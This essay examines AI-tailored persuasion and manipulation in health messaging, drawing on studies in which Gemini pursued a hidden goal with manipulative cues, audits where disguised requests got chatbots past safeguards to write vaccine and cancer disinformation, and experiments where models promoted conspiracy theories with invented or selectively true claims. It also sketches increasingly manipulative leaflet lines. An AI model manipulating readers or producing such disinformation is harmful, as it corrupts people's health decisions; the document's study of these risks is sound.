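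One group read cards with six invented reviews, three praising one supplement and three criticising the other. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the supplements. The researchers instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative cues with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

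The percentages below come from the study's counts:

| Outcome | Review cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened a preference for the promoted supplement | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Agreed to consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

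The first row covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement. They were counted only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full preference for it. The second row covers people who had leaned the other way.

When given only a goal, Gemini was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference, with odds 0.73 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). It also made fewer people switch, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. When told to use manipulative cues, Gemini made more people switch than the cards did, with odds 1.42 times as high (1.11 to 1.82), but it was no better at strengthening existing preferences. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many people agreed to see an adviser or gave up money.

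Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it cautious about health, and that it therefore kept repeating the information in its instructions. People who talked to the version given only a goal rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on investment and 4.3 on policy. The cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because participants believed the reviews came from a focus group.

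The results are hard to apply to a leaflet because the cards were as one-sided as the model. The study also didn't include a group that read balanced information or a group that read nothing, so it can't show whether Gemini would have persuaded more people than an honest leaflet.

The results also varied by country. In the health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their preferences less often than British or American participants, but they were more likely to agree to see an adviser or give up money. A department can't assume that a test in one country will predict results in another.

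### Whether more cues mean more influence

The researchers counted cues only in the conversations about public policy, because they had checked their model judge on that subject. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions on policy or persuaded them to sign a petition or donate.

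People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. These are only correlations. Gemini might, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

The counts are also uncertain. The judge classified 95% of the clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. In the health conversations, telling Gemini to use cues made more people switch supplements, but without a count of the cues it used there, we can't tell whether the cues were the reason.

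The study doesn't answer the main question about tailored leaflets. Akbulut and colleagues didn't tailor the messages to personal traits, and they name highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people as a subject for future research. They also studied only conversations in which the model itself did the persuading, not models writing manipulative material for someone else to send.

### From a relevant detail to exploited guilt

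A tailored message can become manipulative gradually, through changes that each seem small. Suppose an officer asks for an HPV leaflet for rural mothers and keeps asking the model to make it more persuasive. The first draft adds a relevant detail:

> The clinic gives the HPV vaccine on market days, so you can save yourself a second drive.

This gives a mother a practical reason to act, and she can check it. The next draft adds flattery:

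> You've always had good sense about what your children need.

The department has no idea whether this is true. El-Sayed and colleagues see some risk of process harm in building rapport this way, because people who trust a persuader are more open to bad arguments as well as good ones. One compliment is unlikely to mislead anybody, but it does nothing to help a mother decide. Then comes a stereotype:

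> Country mothers don't need a page of statistics. They go with their hearts.

The leaflet now describes an imagined group instead of the reader, and the description is an excuse for giving her fewer reasons. On Klenk's account, this is where manipulation begins if the officer no longer cares whether the leaflet explains anything. In the next draft, the paragraph on side effects disappears, since it was full of statistics. An omitted risk is harder for a mother to notice than a compliment, and she may come to believe that the vaccine has no side effects. That is a faulty belief in Noggle's sense, and the officer is responsible for it if the omission was deliberate. The last draft exploits guilt:

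> If your daughter gets cancer, you'll know that you could have stopped it.

The line is also false, because the vaccine doesn't prevent every case. By now the mother has less information to judge the threat with, and the earlier compliments may have made her less suspicious of it.

A message doesn't have to go through these steps in order. Virginia Slims combined flattery and a stereotype from the start, and a leaflet can omit a risk without flattering anyone. The steps are useful mainly because an officer who approves one draft at a time may compare each draft only with the previous one. Comparing the last draft with the first makes the change much easier to see.

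### Questions for judging a message

Six questions, based on the accounts above, help place a message on this scale. The first two also build on the check against the factual core, and the next two on the questions for choosing a trait.

1. **Is it true?** This includes what the message implies. "Only ten doses left" is useful information if the clinic really is running out and false urgency if more will arrive on Monday.

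2. **Is it complete enough for the decision?** If the officer has left out a risk because it might put a mother off, the message has reached the fourth step, however friendly it is.

3. **Does the trait matter to the advice?** Being rural doesn't affect whether a mother can understand a percentage. If the sentence would be just as useful to everybody, the trait is probably there for flattery or a stereotype.

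4. **Could the department tell her why she got this version?** Imagining the reason printed on the leaflet is a good test here too. But printing it isn't enough to make a message fair, because guilt can work in the open.

5. **Does it address a vulnerability or exploit it?** Parents who fear needles may welcome advice on keeping a child calm. The same fear would help a fraudster to sell them a useless "needle-free vaccine". Klenk discusses another of the literature's examples, in which a worker openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that she will lose a promotion. He hides nothing, but he is using her weakness against her.

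6. **Whose interest does it serve?** The department may want to protect children, meet a vaccination target, or both. To separate the two, the officer can ask whether the department would still send the message if it helped parents decide but didn't raise the number of bookings.

The rural leaflet that mentions market days passes all six if the clinic's timetable is right and the leaflet includes the rest of the core. The leaflet for worried mothers does badly on several, even though everything in it is true. It leaves out side effects, the department would be embarrassed to explain who receives it, and it uses a mother's worry about herself to pressure her to book. The leaflet serves her child's interest, but a plainer one could too.

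People won't always agree on the answers. When Akbulut and colleagues had experts and laypeople label difficult examples of manipulative cues, the two groups agreed no better than chance. An officer should therefore ask several people and treat disagreement as a reason to revise the draft.

### If all persuasion uses psychology

A sceptic could reply that all effective persuasion uses psychology, so there is no line to draw. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. People also dress up for job interviews, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation, even though it gives an employer little rational basis for judging what they are like day to day.

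The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that influencing someone deliberately isn't justified just because some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival out of the door to make him miss a job interview. Similarly, a surgeon who can't avoid framing the choice can still avoid picking the frame that will get the patient to agree.

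This answer doesn't show which deliberate uses of psychology are acceptable. A useful test is whether the message would still persuade a reader who understood how it worked. A patient's story can help people understand a statistic even after they learn why the writer included it, but a false deadline stops working once the reader knows it is false. The test is better at detecting deception than pressure, since Janice could recognize her father's guilt trip and still cancel her holiday.

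Some cases are unclear. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons to exercise but also shames her about her body. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and isn't typically bad, because it includes much of the tact that makes social life easier. Even without a sharp boundary, it is clear that telling a reader a clinic's timetable isn't manipulative and that inventing a shortage is.

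### If health campaigns use fear and guilt

A harder objection is that public health campaigns have long used fear and guilt, with widespread approval. If a government can put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, it seems inconsistent to object to a frightening leaflet about cancer.

Blumenthal-Barby largely defends vivid images on cigarette packets because a public health agency has a duty to protect people's health, can't argue with every smoker individually, and competes with advertising that doesn't rely on argument either. Blumenthal-Barby also guesses that most people would approve of the images, or at least not object. But some smokers would object, and the public might see the images as scare tactics, so Blumenthal-Barby recommends testing beforehand how people perceive such campaigns and involving them in the design.

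Competing with tobacco advertising justifies only some campaigns. *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, from the London School of Economics, distinguishes between a campaign that frees people from the influence of marketing and one that replaces it with a new influence. In its example, a campaign convinces men that smoking is certain to make them impotent, so they throw away their cigarettes. They may be healthier, but they are as manipulated as before.

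Fear is easier to defend than guilt. Smoking causes terrible diseases, so a smoker who feels afraid after seeing one has understood something true. Guilt is suitable only if the person has done something wrong, or is about to. So an advertisement may be right to make people feel guilty about driving drunk with children in the car, but a leaflet is wrong to make a mother feel guilty because she hasn't yet booked an appointment.

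The comparison with cigarette packets also fails when a message is tailored, because public approval of the packets doesn't extend to the leaflet. Everyone sees the same packets, so doctors, journalists and smokers can all complain if a picture exaggerates. A department that tailors its leaflets can send the most frightening version only to the most anxious people, and nobody else may see it.

Even so, many philosophers think the wrongness of manipulation can be outweighed, for instance when a friend uses a trick to stop a woman returning to an abusive partner she has already decided to leave. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would still have been better to find another way to help her. A health department usually has another way, and if a plain account of the risk persuades about as many mothers to book, the department has no excuse for making them feel guilty.

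## Limiting deliberate misuse: audits, safeguards and rules

The six questions help an officer who wants to treat mothers fairly, but they don't stop someone else from asking the same model for a leaflet to frighten those mothers away from the vaccine. The model may refuse to write it, and a law or the company's rules may forbid it. If neither stops the person, they still have to get mothers to read and believe the leaflet.

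### The first audits

In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024; online November 2023), Menz and three colleagues showed how little effort deliberate misuse took. Without specialist knowledge of how to get round a model's safeguards, they used one public model to produce 102 blog posts of disinformation about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes. They aimed the posts at young adults, young parents, older people, pregnant people and people with chronic illnesses. The model also invented patients and doctors to support the claims.

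In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) compared whether five chatbots would refuse to write false health claims. In September 2023, they asked each chatbot for 20 posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and 20 claiming that an alkaline diet cures cancer. They requested equal numbers of posts for young adults, parents, older people and people recently diagnosed with cancer.

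ChatGPT wrote all 40 requested posts, Google's Bard wrote 37, and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, wrote 36. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote none, and each refused another 80 requests in which the researchers disguised what they wanted. ChatGPT, Bard and HuggingChat refused only seven requests in total, too few to show whether any group of readers was better protected than another.

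Copilot and ChatGPT both used GPT-4, so Copilot's refusals probably came from filters that Microsoft had added. Twelve weeks later, however, Copilot wrote the posts when asked directly, while ChatGPT now wrote them only in response to disguised requests. Menz and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft had weakened the safeguards on purpose. They reported the problem to the developers of the three chatbots that had written posts in September, but none confirmed receiving the report, even after a reminder.

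### Six chatbots in November 2025

Two years later, Modi, Alex and colleagues repeated the test on six chatbots through their public websites (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). They sent each chatbot 90 requests, 30 direct and 60 disguised, covering six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

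| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation, direct requests | Disinformation, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

The choice of requests affects a test's results. A test with only direct requests would have ranked Gemini equal to ChatGPT and Claude, although Gemini wrote almost everything the researchers wanted once they disguised the request. Results also change over time. In September 2023, Copilot refused every request and ChatGPT refused none, but their ranking had reversed by the time of this test.

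Even a perfect score leaves some room for failure. If a chatbot produces disinformation in a share r of such cases, the chance that it produces none in 90 independent attempts is

(1 − r)^90

With r = 3.3%, this chance is about 5%. The results make a failure rate much above 3% unlikely for requests like these, but someone who sends hundreds of requests could still get some through. The audit tested no requests in other languages, and the companies have since released newer models. The figures are better evidence that safeguards are uneven and change over time than that any particular chatbot is safe today.

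Models that anyone can download are a further problem because they don't come with the filters on a company's website, and users can retrain them to refuse less.

Modi and colleagues don't break down their results by intended reader, so we can't tell from them whether models are more or less likely to refuse when asked for a post aimed at a particular group, such as parents. The closest evidence is from Zugecova and colleagues, who found that the models they tested refused slightly less often when asked for a targeted article.

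### Whether targeted disinformation persuades anyone

These audits count what chatbots write, but none measured how the text affected readers. In their October 2026 review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues stress this about the posts in the 2024 audit. The posts prove that models can write versions of a false claim for chosen groups. Researchers would have to measure readers' reactions separately to find out whether the targeting makes the claim more persuasive.

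Testing whether targeting makes false messages more persuasive would also require a generic false message for comparison. Trials of honest messages have found little or no benefit from targeting demographic groups, which suggests that targeting might not make lies much more persuasive either. But those trials didn't test a liar's ability to invent a different danger for each group. An honest writer can only choose among the true reasons to have a vaccine, which are much the same for every parent.

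False text can be believable without any targeting. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 697 people judged short posts about health and other scientific subjects. The participants rated false posts by GPT-3, a model from 2020, as true more often than false posts by people.

The strongest evidence on how far a model can mislead people comes from conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, such as that planes spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. These were the results of the first three experiments,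 which all used GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard version also tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. After one participant talked to the model about the chemical-spraying theory, their confidence in it rose from 49% to 99%.

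Afterwards, the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had a model correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately after the conversation and from the same source, whereas a mother who reads a false leaflet may never see one.

Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to influence. More educated people were slightly more resistant, and race and age had no reliable effect. Women changed their minds somewhat more than men, but mainly when the model argued against a conspiracy theory. A deceiver would gain little from choosing readers by these traits, at least for conspiracy theories. The experiments didn't test whether a message written for women works better on women.

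### Telling a model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, and the model remained about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories.

The accuracy instruction worked partly because the model didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the others, it promoted the theory with mostly true claims and had 64% of the standard version's effect. So if a model always promoted the theory when told to, requiring accuracy would remove only about a third of the effect.

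A person who wants to deceive won't add such an instruction, so the developer has to build the same behaviour into the model. The fourth experiment suggests this is possible. Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points, even though the researchers had told the model to promote the theory.

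GPT-5.2 followed instructions to promote a conspiracy theory in 21.4% of conversations, so Costello and colleagues slightly overstate its resistance when they write that it "almost entirely refused". It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini.

Claude tried to promote the conspiracy theory 97% of the time in this experiment, but it refused every request for a false health article in the audit by Modi and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of Claude, and discussing a conspiracy theory is a different task from writing a false health article. Claude's public website may also have had filters that the experiment bypassed. Whatever the reason, a model that refuses to write false health articles may still mislead people in other settings.

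### What an accuracy rule misses

An accuracy rule applies to the claims a message makes, so it can't catch a fact that the message leaves out. Consider an invented post for rural parents:

> Some teenagers faint after the HPV vaccine. Many get a sore arm. And for a lot of us, the clinic is an hour away.

Two simple measures show the problem:

accuracy = true claims in the message / all claims in the message

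coverage = parts of the factual core in the message / all parts of the core

If the clinic is an hour away for many readers, all three claims are true and the post's accuracy is 100%. But the post addresses only one of the five parts of the factual core, the side effects, and mentions only some of them, so its coverage is at most one in five. Telling the model to be accurate would not change the post, because it contains no false claims.

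In the conspiracy experiments, when the standard version tried to promote a theory, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all such conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading with true statements, and warn that neither fact-checkers nor users can easily detect it.

Requiring the core facts would catch the post, and doing so helped in most of the models in Yousefi and colleagues' smoking audit. But someone has to list those facts for each subject, and a company can't do that for every topic its customers write about. A more general rule, such as "never leave out a fact that could change the reader's decision", would leave the model to decide which facts those are. It could also block honest messages, such as a text that reminds parents of Tuesday's vaccination appointment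 without mentioning the benefit, the side effects or the alternatives.

### Reaching people outside an experiment

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that experiments with paid participants leave out the difficult parts of a campaign, which are getting people's attention and, harder still, changing views they already hold. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones.

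Simon cites an estimate that supports this. Persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Writing an argument with a model costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on getting somebody to read it. The Meta advertising test also showed that tailored text can add little when people are free to scroll past it.

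Costello and colleagues found another possible limit in their fourth experiment. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. But participants did not publish these posts, and a person can decide against a vaccine without posting about it.

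Simon's argument is more convincing for elections than for health. Swaying a few voters achieves nothing if they live where their votes won't change the result, but persuading one cancer patient to stop chemotherapy for a false cure does serious harm. That patient may already be searching for a cure, which would make her attention easy to get. The bottlenecks make it less likely that easily produced disinformation will change a whole country's views on vaccines, but they offer less protection to frightened people looking for answers.

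### The European Union's bans

The European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal limit on this kind of persuasion. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

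The same article bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". To fall under this ban, a system must materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use a deceptive technique. Both bans apply if distorting behaviour is the aim or the effect, so a company can break them without meaning to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

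The European Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Harm includes physical, psychological and financial damage, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that offers tailored exercise advice. If it exploits users' weaknesses so that some of them exercise without rest or water and have heart attacks, it breaks the first ban even if its provider never intended this. Lawful persuasion remains allowed under the guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

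Because of the harm threshold, the Act treats manipulative health messages differently depending on what they lead people to do. A company that uses a chatbot to talk cancer patients out of chemotherapy and sell them a diet would probably break the first ban. The guilt-inducing leaflet for worried mothers probably wouldn't, because it leads them to a vaccine that protects their children. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act bans process harm only when outcome harm also occurs or is likely.

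The misleading post about fainting and sore arms falls somewhere between these cases. Missing the vaccine would lead to cancer decades later in a small share of children, and any case would be hard to trace to one post. But the Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, which strengthens the case for applying the Act if a system sends such posts to many thousands of parents.

The Act also focuses on AI systems that themselves use manipulative techniques, so it applies more clearly to a chatbot that talks to patients than to a person who has a model draft a leaflet and then posts it. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no obligations as users under the Act. Someone who uses AI to write anti-vaccine posts as a hobby is therefore largely outside its scope, though other laws may apply.

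### Whether gender, rural residence and education count

The second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, a disability or their social or economic situation, but it doesn't list gender. A system that exploited women's worries would come under it only if it also exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities.

Rural residence isn't listed either, and living in a village isn't a vulnerability in itself. The Act more plausibly covers people who are both poor and far from a doctor, since its preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable situation. A system that sold these people a fake home treatment because they couldn't afford to travel to a clinic would be exploiting their economic situation, and would be using their address only to find them.

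Low education is the least certain of the three. It could count as part of a person's social situation, and the guidelines mention that disadvantaged people often have fewer resources and less digital literacy, which makes exploitation harder for them to recognise. But somebody who left school at sixteen may be well off and well informed. A court would probably ask what made that person vulnerable, and a lack of schooling might not be enough on its own.

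The final Act also left personality out of the second ban, although the European Parliament's 2023 proposal had included people's "known or predicted personality traits". The ban would therefore do little to protect the mothers whom the department chose for their anxiety about being bad parents.

The first ban does not list protected traits, so it covers everyone, including women, rural residents and people with little schooling. It applies only to techniques that are manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm.

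### What company rules cover

Company rules can apply worldwide and before any significant harm occurs, but a company can change them at any time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a commitment not to allow them to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The commitment isn't restricted to politics, so it covers health too.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found no change to the most basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red-line principles. They include the ban on targeted manipulation.

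Two of the other values, "human agency" and "care", also apply to tailored messages. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A leaflet's readers are among those affected, although they never talk to the model. Faithfulness to human intent, however, mainly concerns the people who give the model instructions, so the values conflict if the officer wants a leaflet that frightens mothers.

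The outcome then depends on which rules the user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the hard rules in the February 2025 version. One prohibited the targeted manipulation of political views, but there was no equivalent for health. A specific rule therefore covered a request to manipulate rural women's views on a tax, while only the general commitment covered a request to manipulate their views on a vaccine.

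OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, whatever the subject. The policies also ban political campaigning, but they don't ban health campaigns.

Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, is more explicit about health and forbids creating false or misleading information about medical, health and scientific subjects, regardless of who will read it. Its specific limits on targeting, however, concern political campaigns. The policy therefore allows a truthful vaccine leaflet aimed at rural mothers and forbids a false one whether or not it targets anyone.

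Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is also less strict about text for other readers than about Claude's own statements. Its honesty principles apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. When somebody asks Claude to write persuasive text, it is meant to weigh the likely harm and benefit instead. This is sensible for fiction and debating practice, but whether Claude should write a slanted health leaflet then depends on a judgement about harm, which is difficult when every sentence in the leaflet is true.

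Both companies' bans on deception extend beyond politics, but their detailed rules about targeting focus on it. The rules are least specific about health messages that are targeted and slanted but literally true, which are also the hardest to spot. A request for "a short post for rural parents about side effects of the HPV vaccine" could come from a nurse preparing parents for the appointment or from somebody who wants to scare them off, and the model receives only the request.

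Models don't always follow the rules their developers write, either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against these rules, mostly by having a company's own model judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than its average on avoiding political manipulation, even though OpenAI had written a specific rule about it.
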